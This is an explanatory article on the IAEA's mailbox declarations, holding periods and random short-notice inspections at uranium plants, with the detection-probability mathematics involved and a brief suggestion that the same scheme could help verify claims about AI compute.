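# Mailbox Declarations and Short-Notice Random Inspections: The Nuclear Scheme and Its Use for Verifying AI Compute

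## The problem of verifying a fuel plant without resident inspectors

Mailbox declarations and short-notice random inspections are used together to check a nuclear plant's records without stationing inspectors there. The operator frequently declares its uranium in a record it cannot later change (the mailbox), and keeps each item on site for an agreed time after declaring it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks on the peaceful use of nuclear material, arrive on randomly chosen dates with little or no warning and measure a sample of what they find. If the measurements agree with the declarations, the inspectors can draw a conclusion about a whole year's uranium, most of which they never saw. Two analysts at Brookhaven National Laboratory developed the method in 1984 for a uranium enrichment plant, and the IAEA has since made it part of its approach to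 plants that make reactor fuel.

### What the inspectors have to check

The IAEA's checks, called safeguards, are meant to detect the diversion of declared nuclear material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, every member state without nuclear weapons accepts safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material. A fuel fabrication plant holds a good deal of this material, usually as low-enriched uranium, in which the isotope uranium-235 makes up more than the natural 0.7% but less than 20%. A state would have to enrich this uranium further to make a bomb, but part of the enrichment has already been done.

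The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Fuel Fabrication Plants* (2017) describes how such a plant makes reactor fuel from uranium hexafluoride, which arrives in cylinders. Workers heat a cylinder until the contents vaporise, then use steam and hydrogen in a kiln to turn the gas into uranium dioxide powder. They press the powder into pellets, bake and grind the pellets, load them into rods, and bundle the rods into fuel assemblies for shipment to reactors. The uranium is therefore in countable items at both ends of the plant but loose in the middle, where some of it always ends up as scrap, waste or residue inside the equipment.

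The operator keeps accounts of all this, and about once a year it counts and measures everything on site. The interval between two such inventories is the material balance period. At the end of it the operator works out a figure with the unlovely name of "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

Here PB is the beginning stock, X is everything that came in, Y is everything that went out, and PE is the ending stock. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) states that a plant handling loose material should expect a nonzero figure, because every measurement has some error. For uranium fuel fabrication, it gives the expected uncertainty in closing the balance as a relative standard deviation of 0.3%.

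An invented example shows why the annual balance is not enough. A plant starts the year with 1,000 kg of uranium-235, receives 20,000 kg and ships 19,800 kg, so it should finish with 1,200 kg. If the operator removes 75 kg, the year-end count is 1,125 kg and the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 75 kg. The standard deviation of the measurement error is 0.3% of 20,000 kg, or 60 kg. The missing uranium is therefore little more than one standard deviation, and an honest operator could easily report the same MUF.

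A bolder operator can eliminate the discrepancy by falsifying its records. If it records shipments of 19,875 kg instead of 19,800 kg, or understates its receipts by the same 75 kg, MUF is exactly zero. The stock will then match the books in December, however carefully the inspectors count it. To detect the falsification, someone has to compare the cylinders coming in and the assemblies going out with the operator's records of them.

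### How much, how soon and how surely

Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in the Brookhaven paper *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, wrote that the IAEA's goal for low-enriched uranium at enrichment plants was a 50% probability of detecting the diversion of 75 kg of contained uranium-235 within one year. The IAEA calls this amount a significant quantity. It is roughly the amount with which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in the process. At 5% enrichment, 1.5 tonnes of uranium contain that much uranium-235. For highly enriched uranium (20% or more), the significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235, and Boyer and colleagues gave a detection deadline of one month.

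The 75 kg figure in this goal is still in use, according to the IAEA's 2022 glossary. The 50% figure is now one of several options. Inspectors planning a sample commonly choose between low, medium and high verification levels, with nominal detection probabilities of 20%, 50% and 90%. The actual probability can be lower if the instrument sometimes fails to detect a defective item.

The IAEA used to apply the same criteria to every plant of a given type. It now writes a separate approach for each country, based on an analysis of how that country might acquire weapons material, and each approach sets the required probability and the time allowed. The 2006 goal is still a sensible benchmark for working through the mathematics, but because these approaches are internal documents, an outsider can't assume that it applies to any particular plant today.

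The 50% standard, which may seem low for nuclear weapons material, is the chance of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity in one year. A state that diverted that amount two years in a row would face a 75% chance of being caught by the end of the second year, if the two years' inspections were independent. The IAEA also aims to deter diversion, though it acknowledges that nobody can really quantify deterrence.

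### What a fixed timetable misses

IAEA inspectors verify the physical inventory at a fuel plant about once a year. They can check flows of material at interim inspections, but each inspection covers only what is in the building that day. If inspectors visit on the first of every month, they never see a cylinder that arrives on the 3rd and goes into the process on the 10th, or an assembly that the plant finishes on the 5th and ships on the 20th.

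Short stays like these are ordinary. The IAEA tried out random inspections in 1993 at the Westinghouse fuel plant in Columbia, South Carolina. *Field Test of Short-Notice Random Inspections for Inventory-Change Verification* (Fishbone, Moussalli and colleagues, 1994) reports that staff there packed about 40% of the assemblies within a week of making them. The operator also knows the inspection timetable, which matters more than the percentage. It can keep honest records around the first of the month and falsify them in the second week. Even without a fixed timetable, the standard safeguards agreement normally gives the operator of a low-enriched uranium plant a week's notice of a routine inspection.

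If a plant held every item until the next visit, inspectors could check each one before it shipped. Scheduled inspection of enrichment plants worked roughly this way when Boyer and colleagues wrote, with twelve inspections a year and a nominal holding time of 30 days. Under this rule, a fuel plant that packs two in five assemblies within a week would have to delay deliveries or build much more storage.

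Inspectors could also stay at the plant. The standard agreement foresees something close to that, continuous inspection, for plants with large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but the expense is harder to justify for low-enriched uranium. Sanborn and Lu's *A Review of Existing Model of No-Notice Randomized Inspection* describes a Canadian trial in the 1980s that covered four plants handling loose uranium and a large number of reactors. Checking every flow of fresh fuel between them would have taken 250 to 1,000 inspector-days a year, or about one to just over three full-time inspectors at the IAEA's conversion of 300 inspector-days to a person-year. That would have covered only one part of one country's fuel cycle, and the IAEA had to find the inspectors from a fixed inspection budget while the number of plants kept growing. One author whom Sanborn and Lu review estimated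 in 1987 that the IAEA would have to double the amount of material it safeguarded per inspector-day.

The Canadians were trying a different way to reduce inspection work, the "zone approach". Inspectors treated all the facilities as a single accounting area, ignored the flows inside it, and took stock everywhere at nearly the same time so that uranium could not be moved between plants and counted twice. This added only 8 inspection days a year, compared with the hundreds needed to check the flows. Some experts thought near-simultaneous inventories across a national industry were impractical, but the Canadian trial largely managed them. Random inspection offered a way to keep checking the flows at each plant with less work.

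### From surprise visits to a conclusion about the whole year

The idea of surprise inspections came from uranium enrichment plants. A centrifuge plant spins uranium hexafluoride gas to concentrate the uranium-235, passing it through long chains of machines called cascades. A plant built for reactor fuel might secretly produce highly enriched uranium, so inspectors wanted to see the cascade halls, but the owners wanted to protect the design of their centrifuges. Such disagreements, above all over access to sensitive areas, held up a common approach for more than a decade, according to *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017).

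The Hexapartite Safeguards Project, which began in November 1980, brought together the United States, Japan, Australia, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands with the two inspectorates, the IAEA and its European counterpart, Euratom. They agreed on limited-frequency unannounced access, which Menzel, in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, describes as the best solution for commercial plants. The operator must let inspectors into the cascade halls within two hours of a request, either during a routine inspection or on a wholly unannounced visit. *Gamma techniques for IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) safeguards* dates the decision to 4 February 1983, and Boyer and colleagues write that the project ended that March.

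For plants of up to about 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year (the industry's measure of enrichment capacity), the participants expected 4 to 12 visits a year to the cascade halls. The number depended on how long an operator would need to rearrange the cascades and produce a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium. Sanborn and Lu call this the first formal adoption of a randomised inspection scheme.

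A few surprise visits can work in a cascade hall because piping that an operator has altered to make weapons-grade material will probably still be altered a week later. A cylinder of uranium hexafluoride, however, can leave the plant between visits. For cylinders, the Hexapartite participants relied on 12 to 15 routine visits a year outside the halls, and agreed that inspectors should have the chance to verify material before the operator fed it into the plant or shipped it out. They still needed a way to use intermittent visits to draw conclusions about cylinders that no inspector had seen.

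L. M. Brenner suggested an approach to this problem in 1983, in a private communication known from citations in other papers. David Gordon and Jonathan Sanborn of Brookhaven analysed it in *Approach to IAEA material-balance verification with intermittent inspection* (1984), written for the Portsmouth enrichment plant in Ohio. Portsmouth was a difficult case because it was to send all its enriched and depleted uranium to American facilities that were not eligible for IAEA safeguards, so an inspector who missed a cylinder at Portsmouth could not check it at its destination.

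Gordon and Sanborn proposed that the operator irrevocably declare each cylinder's contents to a mailbox and then hold the cylinder for an agreed period. The inspectorate would list possible inspection dates, close enough together for every cylinder to be on site on at least one of them, and choose the actual dates from the list at random. Inspectors would then test whether the operator's declarations were true, rather than look for signs of forbidden activity in the cascade hall as they did under the Hexapartite approach. They could extend the result to declarations about items that had left the plant long before.

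The standard safeguards agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, permits the IAEA to carry out some of its routine inspections without advance notice, "in accordance with the principle of random sampling". In the 1990s the IAEA concluded that its existing powers allowed unannounced inspections at agreed points in declared facilities.

### When a sample can speak for the rest

Random dates alone do not justify a conclusion about a year's production. Fishbone and colleagues list three conditions:

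1. Every item in the population must be available for selection.
2. The operator must declare the nuclear content of the items before knowing which ones the inspectors will verify.
3. The operator must not alter an item's identity or content between learning of its selection and the measurement.

Each condition blocks one way an operator could cheat while showing inspectors only accurately declared items. If some assemblies leave the plant within hours of completion, inspectors can never sample them, and an operator who wants to hide something will hide it among them. The inspectors' conclusion then covers only the assemblies that stayed. The possible inspection dates therefore have to match the holding time, so that every item is at the plant on at least one of them.

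The mailbox is meant to ensure that the operator declares its figures before the inspectors choose which items to measure. An operator that filled in its records after the inspectors had picked five assemblies could write true figures for those five and false ones for the rest. All five measurements would match the records, and the inspectors would learn nothing about the other assemblies. If the operator has already declared a figure for every item, the random draw might expose any false one.

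The ban on later alterations covers the hours between selecting items at random and measuring them. In the 1993 trial, inspectors did most of the measuring after the first day of a visit. This would have left time to replace a dummy assembly with a real one, so they put temporary seals on the selected items.

Where all three conditions hold, the inspectors can treat what they measured as a random sample of the whole material balance period. In the IAEA's glossary, "100% verification coverage" of transfers of nuclear material within a country means that every transfer might be inspected, though it could easily be misread to mean that every transfer is inspected. Fishbone and colleagues claim only that random visits do significantly better than the same number of scheduled visits that leave gaps, even if the chance of detection is small. The comparison is fair, since an operator that falsifies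 only between scheduled visits runs almost no risk from them. But the IAEA's stated goal is a 50% chance of detection, and reaching that takes enough visits, long enough holding times and enough measurements on each visit.

None of the three conditions depends on uranium, which is why the scheme interests people who want to check claims about artificial intelligence. Training an AI model means adjusting its internal numbers on large amounts of data until it performs well, and inference means running the finished model to produce answers or actions. Developers do both on AI accelerators ("AI chips"), which are built for these calculations and housed in data centres. Compute verification means checking an operator's claims about how many of these chips it has, where they are, and what it has used them for. The comparison is timely in 2026 because people are arguing over how fast AI development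 should go, and especially how much of it developers should hand over to AI systems. In July an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", called for tools to pace automated AI development. Rival developers would have little reason to trust each other to keep to a limit on computing unless someone could check it. Permanent inspectors in every large data centre would be costly and unwelcome, for much the same reasons as at a fuel plant. A chip in a rack is similar enough to a cylinder in a yard for the analogy to be worth trying. A computation is harder to check, because it may finish in minutes and leave an inspector nothing to examine except the records the operator chose to keep.

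## How declarations, holding periods and surprise visits work together

The 1993 trial at the Westinghouse plant in Columbia is a good example of how the scheme works, because Fishbone and colleagues recorded what the plant's staff and the inspectors each had to do. Suppose workers there finish a fuel assembly on a Tuesday, under the rules that applied in the trial's first months.

On Wednesday an employee copies the latest changes in the plant's stock onto a diskette and inserts it into a computer that the IAEA has sealed inside a metal case. One entry gives the assembly's identification, production date and uranium content. The plant can't withdraw that entry, and it is supposed to leave the assembly in storage, unpacked, until the following Tuesday.

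On Thursday morning inspectors arrive at the plant unexpectedly. They open the case, copy everything the plant has filed since their last visit, and work out which assemblies should still be in storage, including the Tuesday assembly. They pick a few at random. If the Tuesday assembly is among them, they put a temporary seal on it that day and measure it on Friday. The next week the plant packs the assembly in a shipping container and later sends it to a reactor, filing an entry for each event.

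Most assemblies are not checked while they are in storage, either because no inspector comes or because inspectors pick others. But the plant must declare each assembly and keep it available without knowing whether it will be checked.

### What the operator declares

Westinghouse staff filed four types of event:

- **Birth:** a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride arrives, or workers finish an assembly.
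- **Change:** the plant amends the accounting figures for an item.
- **Death:** workers connect a cylinder to the process, or pack an assembly.
- **Shipment:** an assembly leaves the plant.

An assembly "dies" when workers pack it, though it may stay in the building for some time. Inspectors can't readily measure an assembly once it is packed, so the trial counted its residence time from production to packing. A cylinder needs no shipment entry because its contents go into the process. Anyone who knows the stock on one date can use the births and deaths since then to calculate what it should be on a later date.

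Each entry carried the plant's date for the event, and the sealed computer added the date it received the entry. The second date matters because inspectors can properly test an assembly only between its declaration and its packing. If the plant finishes an assembly on Tuesday, declares it on Friday and packs it the next Tuesday, the assembly has spent seven days in storage but only four as a declared item. If the plant packs an assembly before declaring it, inspectors cannot compare the assembly with its declaration. Westinghouse filed nothing at weekends, so it normally declared Friday's assemblies on Monday.

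A later American trial needed more detail. From December 1997 to July 1998 the IAEA monitored the dilution of highly enriched uranium that the United States had declared surplus to national-security needs. The trial took place in the gaseous diffusion plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, whereas Gordon and Sanborn had designed the original scheme for the centrifuge plant. Workers connected cylinders of highly enriched uranium hexafluoride to nine feed stations, and the gas flowed from there into a much larger stream of low-enriched uranium.

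Aronson and Gordon (2000), in *The "Mailbox" Computer System for the IAEA Verification Experiment on HEU Downblending*, list 22 data fields for each event. The shift supervisor typed in the ones that only someone on the spot could know:

- the cylinder's identification number and its feed station
- whether workers had connected or disconnected it, with the date and time
- its gross weight and its tare weight (the weight of the empty cylinder), in grams
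- up to four lines of explanation.

The inspectors' software calculated or looked up most of the rest. The operator had supplied the purity and enrichment of the uranium in every cylinder before the experiment began, so the supervisors had less to type. This also committed the operator to those figures before the first random inspection.

With these figures the software could calculate the uranium-235 in a cylinder by multiplying the net weight by the purity and the enrichment. For example, a hypothetical cylinder might hold 50 kg of hexafluoride at 70% enrichment, roughly the average for the experiment. Uranium makes up about 67.5% of the compound's weight, so the cylinder would contain 50 × 0.675 × 0.70, or about 23.6 kg of uranium-235. That is nearly one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium, so a mistyped weight could matter a good deal.

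The supervisor could fix a typing error while the entry was still on the plant's own computer. Once the entry was in the mailbox, the supervisor could correct it only by filing another entry, marked "e" for error correction, with the date and time of the original event. The software identified events only by date and time, so no two events could share a minute. If workers connected two cylinders at 14:05, the supervisor had to record one at 14:05 and the other at 14:06.

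The inspectors' laptop applied these corrections to its running history of the experiment. Both the original entry and the correction stayed in the inspectors' downloaded file and in a dated backup inside the mailbox, so a supervisor could correct an honest mistake but not erase the record of it. The mailbox also recorded when each correction arrived. An inspector would have reason to treat a correction from the same shift differently from one that arrived after the inspection had begun.

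### The sealed computer

The Westinghouse mailbox was an ordinary desktop computer in a specially made aluminium case. The case had two openings, one for a diskette drive and the other for the power and monitor cables. The IAEA had locked the keyboard inside. Each day, staff switched the machine on, a program started by itself, and they inserted the diskette. They could add to the file but could not type a command to open or edit it.

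A case like this is a tamper-indicating enclosure. Someone with a drill could break into it, but inspectors could see the damage on their next visit and would then no longer be able to rely on the declarations stored inside. Westinghouse also faxed its data to Vienna every day, so anyone who altered the file would have had to explain why it differed from the copies the IAEA already held.

For Portsmouth, Sandia National Laboratories built a case in three pieces. Two enclosed the computer and the third, a small cover, blocked the keyboard socket. The IAEA closed all three with metal seals and wire. The keyboard sat nearby, but the operator could not use it while the socket was covered. Inspectors had to remove only the small cover to take control of the computer.

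When anyone switched the machine on, the screen showed the question "Are you an inspector?" If nobody typed "Y" within a few seconds, the program treated the user as the operator and prompted for a diskette. Only the seal over the keyboard socket prevented the operator from typing "Y".

At Portsmouth, each declaration began as a paper form, which the worker at the feed station filled in and faxed to the local control room. There the supervisor entered a password on a second computer, typed in the data, checked it on screen and printed a copy. The program wrote the finished entries to a diskette and erased them from that computer, and the supervisor carried the diskette to the mailbox on the same table. The process was clumsy, but inspectors could consult the forms and printouts when an entry looked wrong.

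The American government classified the cylinder data as confidential, so the operator could not fax it off the site. IAEA headquarters in Vienna therefore had no daily copy, and inspectors read the file only at the plant, where they analysed it on a laptop and followed agreed rules for handling the diskette.

The IAEA could check the declarations against other evidence. Scales under the nine feed stations sent readings to an IAEA computer every ten seconds, and the computer stored the weights every half hour. Two cameras photographed the stations. If a supervisor had entered a false connection time, inspectors could have compared it with the weight records and pictures, all held in equipment under IAEA seal. Few fuel plants have this much instrumentation around each declared item, so Portsmouth is better evidence that a mailbox can work with classified data than that a mailbox is sufficient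 by itself.

### Electronic mailboxes

The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Facilitating IAEA Verification Activities* (2014) describes the usual mailbox as a secure electronic store to which the operator sends near-real-time data. Operators no longer have to carry a diskette to a sealed computer. The data cover changes in stock and can also include operating records, production schedules and shipping dates. Operators can still leave paper printouts in a locked physical box, though the IAEA prefers that they don't.

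The operator can send the data straight to the IAEA, to the national safeguards authority for forwarding, or to both at once. Inspectors can read it before they travel or when they arrive. If the network fails, the plant uses telephone and fax. The guide also warns that the volume of data can become a problem for everyone, and advises the parties to agree in advance on what the operator should send.

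The IAEA uses encryption, time stamps and digital signatures to authenticate the data. A digital signature is a code calculated from a message with a secret key. If someone without the key changes the message, the code no longer matches. But the operator has its own key, and could sign a false declaration or a second version of an old one. The aluminium case prevented the operator from secretly replacing a declaration by keeping the only editable copy out of its reach. An electronic system provides equivalent protection if the IAEA already holds the first version, or if that version is stored where the operator can't edit it.

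The route a declaration takes to the IAEA matters because safeguards exist to detect diversion by states. A national authority that forwards declarations could in principle delay one until it knew whether inspectors were coming. A time stamp guards against this only if it comes from a clock that neither the operator nor the state controls. Sending declarations directly to the IAEA, or to the IAEA and the national authority at the same time, is safer in this respect.

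Little public information is available about the systems individual plants use to file their daily declarations. The IAEA's State Declarations Portal (SDP), a secure website launched in 2017, serves states and regional authorities, and an outsider can't infer from it how any particular plant files.

### How long the operator must hold an item

The residence time burdens fuel plant operators, who must leave a newly delivered cylinder in storage when they might prefer to use it, and keep a finished assembly unpacked when a customer may be waiting. The IAEA's 2017 design guide therefore calls for enough segregated storage to hold newly delivered material for the agreed time. It says that operators normally report receipts and shipments on the day they happen, and that the IAEA may ask for the schedule in advance.

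At Westinghouse, the inspectors planned on assemblies being held for seven days until the end of June 1993 and for four days in July and August. The plant did not always hold them that long, because it had deliveries to make. The IAEA's 2014 guide gives a normal holding period of one to three working days for cylinders, uranium dioxide powder, and finished rods or assemblies. With a one-day period, practically every working day has to be a possible inspection date, or some items will arrive and leave between the possible dates.

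The longer an operator holds each cylinder, the fewer random inspections the IAEA needs to make. Boyer and colleagues worked out four combinations for an enrichment plant with a capacity of 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year. With 6 random inspections a year, the operator would have to hold each cylinder for 32 days, with 10 for 20 days, with 14 for 14 days and with 18 for 11 days. In each case, the number of inspections multiplied by the number of days is roughly 200. Boyer and colleagues favoured 10 to 14 inspections a year because they thought that operators would probably refuse the longest holding time and that the IAEA would not want to make the most frequent inspections.

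The Portsmouth rule took a different form, because the cylinders there were emptying during their residence time. The operator agreed to leave each one connected to its feed station for a minimum period that depended on its diameter and on how much hexafluoride it held, as Aronson and Gordon set out:

| Minimum time connected | 5-inch cylinder | 8-inch cylinder | 12-inch cylinder |
|---|---|---|---|
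| 18 hours | up to 3 kg | up to 3 kg | up to 6 kg |
| 42 hours | 3–7.5 kg | 3–9 kg | 6–15 kg |
| 66 hours | over 7.5 kg | 9–18 kg | 15–33 kg |
| 90 hours | – | 18–33 kg | 33–52 kg |
| 114 hours | – | 33–62 kg | 52–74 kg |
| 138 hours | – | over 62 kg | 74–110 kg |
| 162 hours | – | – | 110–149 kg |
| 186 hours | – | – | over 149 kg |

Each step adds one day. The hypothetical cylinder with 50 kg of hexafluoride has to stay connected for 114 hours if it is an 8-inch cylinder. If workers connect it at 10:00 on Monday, they may not remove it before 04:00 on Saturday. Inspectors who arrive before then should find it at its station.

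Sometimes the operator had a good reason to remove a cylinder before the agreed minimum time, such as a blocked valve, and the supervisor would explain this in the notes. The inspectors' software subtracted the minimum from the actual length of each connection, so an early removal showed up as a negative number. It also calculated the delay between each event and its entry in the mailbox. A negative delay meant that the supervisor had declared an event before it happened, and the inspectors had to ask why.

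### From the gate to the measurement

According to Fishbone and colleagues, most of the Westinghouse inspectors travelled from the IAEA's regional office in Canada and went straight to the plant without giving notice. The IAEA's 2014 guide allows some notice for short-notice inspections, typically less than 48 or 24 hours, depending on what the IAEA and the state have agreed. For an unannounced inspection, the inspectors hand over the notification at the gate.

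Surprise inspections only work if someone can let the inspectors in. Some countries require a government official to attend every inspection, and the official may work hours away. The guide recommends letting someone at the plant act for the government until the official arrives, and it also recommends practice runs. Several countries have changed their laws to make unannounced inspections easier.

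At Portsmouth the inspectors could come at any hour, including weekends and holidays. The parties expected them to reach the cylinders in about an hour on weekdays between 7:30 and 16:00, and in up to three hours at other times. Cascade halls at centrifuge plants have a similar limit of two hours. An operator could still disconnect a cylinder in that time. Boyer and colleagues proposed cameras at the feed and withdrawal stations of enrichment plants. The IAEA could switch them on when it announced an inspection, to record anything that happened before the inspectors arrived.

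On arrival at Westinghouse, the inspectors asked for the plant's list of its stock, which took staff about an hour and a quarter on average to produce. They also unsealed the mailbox, copied the new entries and sealed it again. Their software produced a second list by starting from the stock they had established on the previous visit, adding the births and subtracting the deaths. The plant had filed the entries behind this list before it knew about the inspection. The inspectors compared the two lists with each other and with the items on the floor.

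On an average visit, the mailbox data showed about 160 assemblies in stock, but only about 24 of these were still within their planned residence time. The inspectors then identified those assemblies by their tags, and sometimes by their serial numbers, and chose their sample from them.

The other 136 assemblies in the same storage area were left out because the plant was free to pack them in any order. If it had wanted to hide a falsely declared assembly, it could have packed that one first and left the accurately declared ones behind, so a sample of the leftovers might be badly biased. By contrast, every assembly within its residence time was supposed to be there, and a missing one would itself need explaining.

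On average, the inspectors needed about three hours from arrival to identify the assemblies they would verify, and they sealed these until they could measure them. Per visit, they checked about three assemblies for gamma rays, a quick test for gross defects, and measured the uranium-235 in about two with a neutron collar.

The collar fits around part of the assembly. The IAEA's design guide explains that inspectors combine its reading with the length of the assembly that contains fuel, which they find with a handheld probe. The two measurements give the total uranium-235, which the inspectors can compare with the declared figure. They need to work somewhere that passing uranium does not disturb the readings, or the plant has to stop other movements while they measure.

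The procedure at Portsmouth was similar, but Aronson and Gordon describe a refinement in which the software drew up two lists of cylinders that should be at the feed stations. The first list had cylinders whose minimum holding time had not yet run out. The second had cylinders that the operator had connected but not yet declared disconnected, however long they had been there. If a cylinder on the first list was missing, the operator had either broken the holding rule or made a false entry. If a missing cylinder was only on the second list, the operator might just have been slow to declare the disconnection.

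The inspectors could measure the enrichment of every cylinder in the feed area from its gamma rays, usually without disconnecting it. They could also ask the operator to detach any four of the nine cylinders and weigh them on the plant's scale, which the inspectors could check with their own standard weights. The inspectors emptied the mailbox's current file only after their laptop had read the data successfully, and the mailbox still kept a backup.

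### When the lists don't match

Some mismatches are inevitable in a working plant. An assembly finished on the morning of an inspection is on the floor before anyone has declared it. The IAEA's 2014 guide notes that a plant's own accounts may also omit changes from the previous day, because many systems update overnight. Fishbone and colleagues list other causes: items that inspectors could not reach, limits in their own software, and data errors.

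One mistyped digit can produce two mismatches, because the declared assembly seems to be missing and an undeclared one seems to have taken its place. A dishonest operator might produce the same pattern, so the inspectors at Westinghouse checked the plant's original documents and asked the staff for explanations. An explanation is more credible when it rests on a record made before the inspectors arrived, such as the paper form from a Portsmouth feed station, than when it rests on someone's memory of what must have happened.

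The IAEA doesn't usually share its measurement results with the operator or the national authority unless there is a problem to resolve. The state does receive the overall inspection results and the IAEA's conclusions.

### What happens without each part

At Westinghouse, a different measure met each of the three conditions for drawing a conclusion from a sample. The holding period kept assemblies available for inspection, the mailbox recorded the plant's declarations before an inspection, and the temporary seals guarded against later alterations. To see how much depends on each measure, suppose the plant declared the Tuesday assembly's full uranium content but filled some of its rods with natural uranium.

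Without a holding period, the plant can declare the assembly on Wednesday morning and pack it that afternoon. When the inspectors arrive on Thursday, the mailbox contains records of the assembly's production and packing, both filed on time and consistent with each other. But the inspectors have nothing left to measure, so they cannot test whether the declaration was false.

If the plant holds the assembly but there is no mailbox, the inspectors have only the plant's own list, which the staff take more than an hour to prepare. In that time the staff can enter the true uranium content for any false assembly still on the floor, and they can restore the inflated figure after the inspectors leave.

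Without seals, the plant could swap in a sound assembly with a copied serial number on Thursday night. At Portsmouth, rapid access, the scales and the cameras guarded against such changes. These measures suited cylinders that had to keep feeding the process during the inspection.

The second condition also depends on surprise. If the holding period is seven days and the plant's operator learns that the next inspection will be on the 20th, the operator can safely file a false declaration for an assembly finished on the 2nd and packed on the 9th, however well the mailbox works.

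## The chance of catching a false or missing declaration

An operator that wants to divert uranium from a plant with a mailbox can deceive the inspectors in two ways. It can declare every item but falsify a few entries, for example by claiming the full uranium content for a dummy assembly. Or it can produce extra material and declare none of it.

A falsely declared assembly is on the inspectors' list, so a random draw can select it. The chance of catching it depends on how many items the inspectors measure and whether the assembly is still on site when they arrive. An undeclared cylinder is not on the list, so inspectors could measure every declared item and find nothing wrong. To catch it, they have to arrive while the cylinder is there. The two problems need different formulas, and an inspection plan that does well on one can do badly on the other.

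### How many items to measure

Suppose a plant makes 1,000 fuel assemblies a year, each containing 18.75 kg of uranium-235. To divert one significant quantity (75 kg), the operator has to falsify four of them completely. The inspectors measure n assemblies, chosen at random from the year's output, and recognise any false one they measure.

The probability that a given false assembly is left out of the random draw is 1 − n/1,000, and the probability that all four are left out is about (1 − n/1,000)^4. For a 50% chance of detection, this second probability must equal 0.5. The fourth root of 0.5 is 0.841, so n/1,000 is 0.159 and the inspectors need to check about 159 assemblies.

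In general, if N is the number of items, m the number that the operator must falsify and β the accepted chance of missing the diversion:

n = N(1 − β^(1/m))

Boyer and colleagues give this as the standard IAEA method. It is an approximation, because the four false assemblies' chances of escaping the draw aren't quite independent. If the draw misses one, all n checks fall on the other 999 assemblies, so each remaining false one is slightly more likely to be checked. The exact calculation gives almost the same result here, with a detection probability of 50.03% for 159 checks.

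Confidence gets expensive quickly. In the same plant a 20% chance of detection takes about 54 checks and a 90% chance about 438.

The operator could also take a little from many assemblies. If it removes half the uranium-235 from each of eight, m is 8 and the inspectors need only 83 checks. If it removes 5% from each of 80, they need 9, but each check must then detect a 5% shortfall, which a quick gamma-ray reading won't do. The IAEA therefore plans for gross defects (all or most of the material is missing), partial defects (a sizeable fraction is missing) and bias defects (a small fraction is missing from many items). It divides the sample among measurement methods according to their errors. For cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, inspectors look for the larger defects with non-destructive assay (NDA), which measures the contents from outside, and for bias defects with destructive analysis,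 in which a laboratory tests a small sample of the material.

An operator might falsify declarations only for incoming cylinders or only for finished assemblies, so inspectors plan separately for each stratum, a group of similar items that they sample together. Joyce, Annadevula and colleagues (2021) note in *Stochastic Model Simulation for Evaluation Of Spent Fuel Pond Inventory Verification* that the IAEA calculates a detection probability for every stratum, both to plan inspections and to judge their effectiveness.

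Under the formula, the number of checks grows with the number of items at a plant, because the significant quantity stays at 75 kg however much uranium passes through. In *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Inspection Frequency and Remote Monitoring Issues* (2010), Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory calculated the number of checks for enrichment plants of different sizes. For a 50% chance of detection, a plant with a capacity of 500 tonnes of separative work a year needs 72 checks annually, 20 of them by destructive analysis. A 9,000-tonne plant needs about 1,280, of which 356 are destructive. Accepting a 20% chance of detection cuts the totals to 27 and 457. The team used the 20% chance for countries with an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and wider access.

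### Visits and holding time

The sample-size formula treats the year's 1,000 assemblies as if they were lined up in one hall. Inspectors who visit a few times a year meet only the assemblies in residence on those days. H. Nishimura, at the Japanese fuel maker Nuclear Fuel Industries, developed a formula in 2004 that includes the visits. If inspectors always recognise a false item they measure, it reduces to:

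P = 1 − [1 − (m/N)(c/a)]^(aV)

P is the detection probability, V is the number of visits a year, a is the number of items on site at any time and c is the number the inspectors check on each visit. As before, m of the year's N items are false.

Suppose inspectors visit the fuel plant 14 times a year and the operator holds each assembly for 14 days. About 38 assemblies are then on site at any time (1,000 × 14/365). Nishimura's formula gives a 50% chance of detection if the inspectors check 12 or 13 assemblies per visit, or about 173 a year. The earlier formula gave 159 because it assumed that inspectors never draw the same assembly twice, whereas Nishimura's treats each check as an independent draw with a 0.4% chance of hitting a false item. The two results differ by about 9%, which is small compared with the uncertainty about what an operator would do. Both assume that the false assemblies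 are spread through the year, but an operator choosing its timing strategically might bunch them together.

The table below shows the four plans that Boyer and colleagues drew up for a 1,000-tonne enrichment plant. The last column is calculated on the assumption that inspectors choose each date independently. A cylinder held for H days then escapes one visit with probability 1 − H/365 and all V visits with probability (1 − H/365)^V.

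| Random visits a year | Holding time | Length of each visit | Chance that a given cylinder is on site during some visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32 days | 5 days | 42.3% |
| 10 | 20 days | 3 days | 43.1% |
| 14 | 14 days | 3 days | 42.2% |
| 18 | 11 days | 2 days | 42.4% |

The four plans give inspectors almost the same chance of being on site with a given cylinder. The percentages count each visit as one day, so they slightly understate this chance. Inspectors measure only some of the items they find. In the fuel-plant example, they check about a third of the assemblies, so each false assembly has roughly a 16% chance of being checked during the year. The operator needs all four false assemblies to escape checking, which raises the overall chance of detection to 50%.

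Boyer and colleagues found their combinations with the formula that Gordon and Sanborn derived in 1984. With the symbols changed to match those above, it is:

P = S × V × (F/365) × integer part of [(H + (m − 1)F + L)/F + 1]

F is the number of days it takes to fill or empty one cylinder, L is the length of a visit, and S is the chance that inspectors select a false cylinder if one is there. The formula divides the year into steps of F days. V × F/365 is the average number of visits that begin in one step. The term in brackets is the number of steps in which a visit would find at least one false cylinder, allowing for the holding time, the time the plant takes to process the other false cylinders, and the days the inspectors stay.

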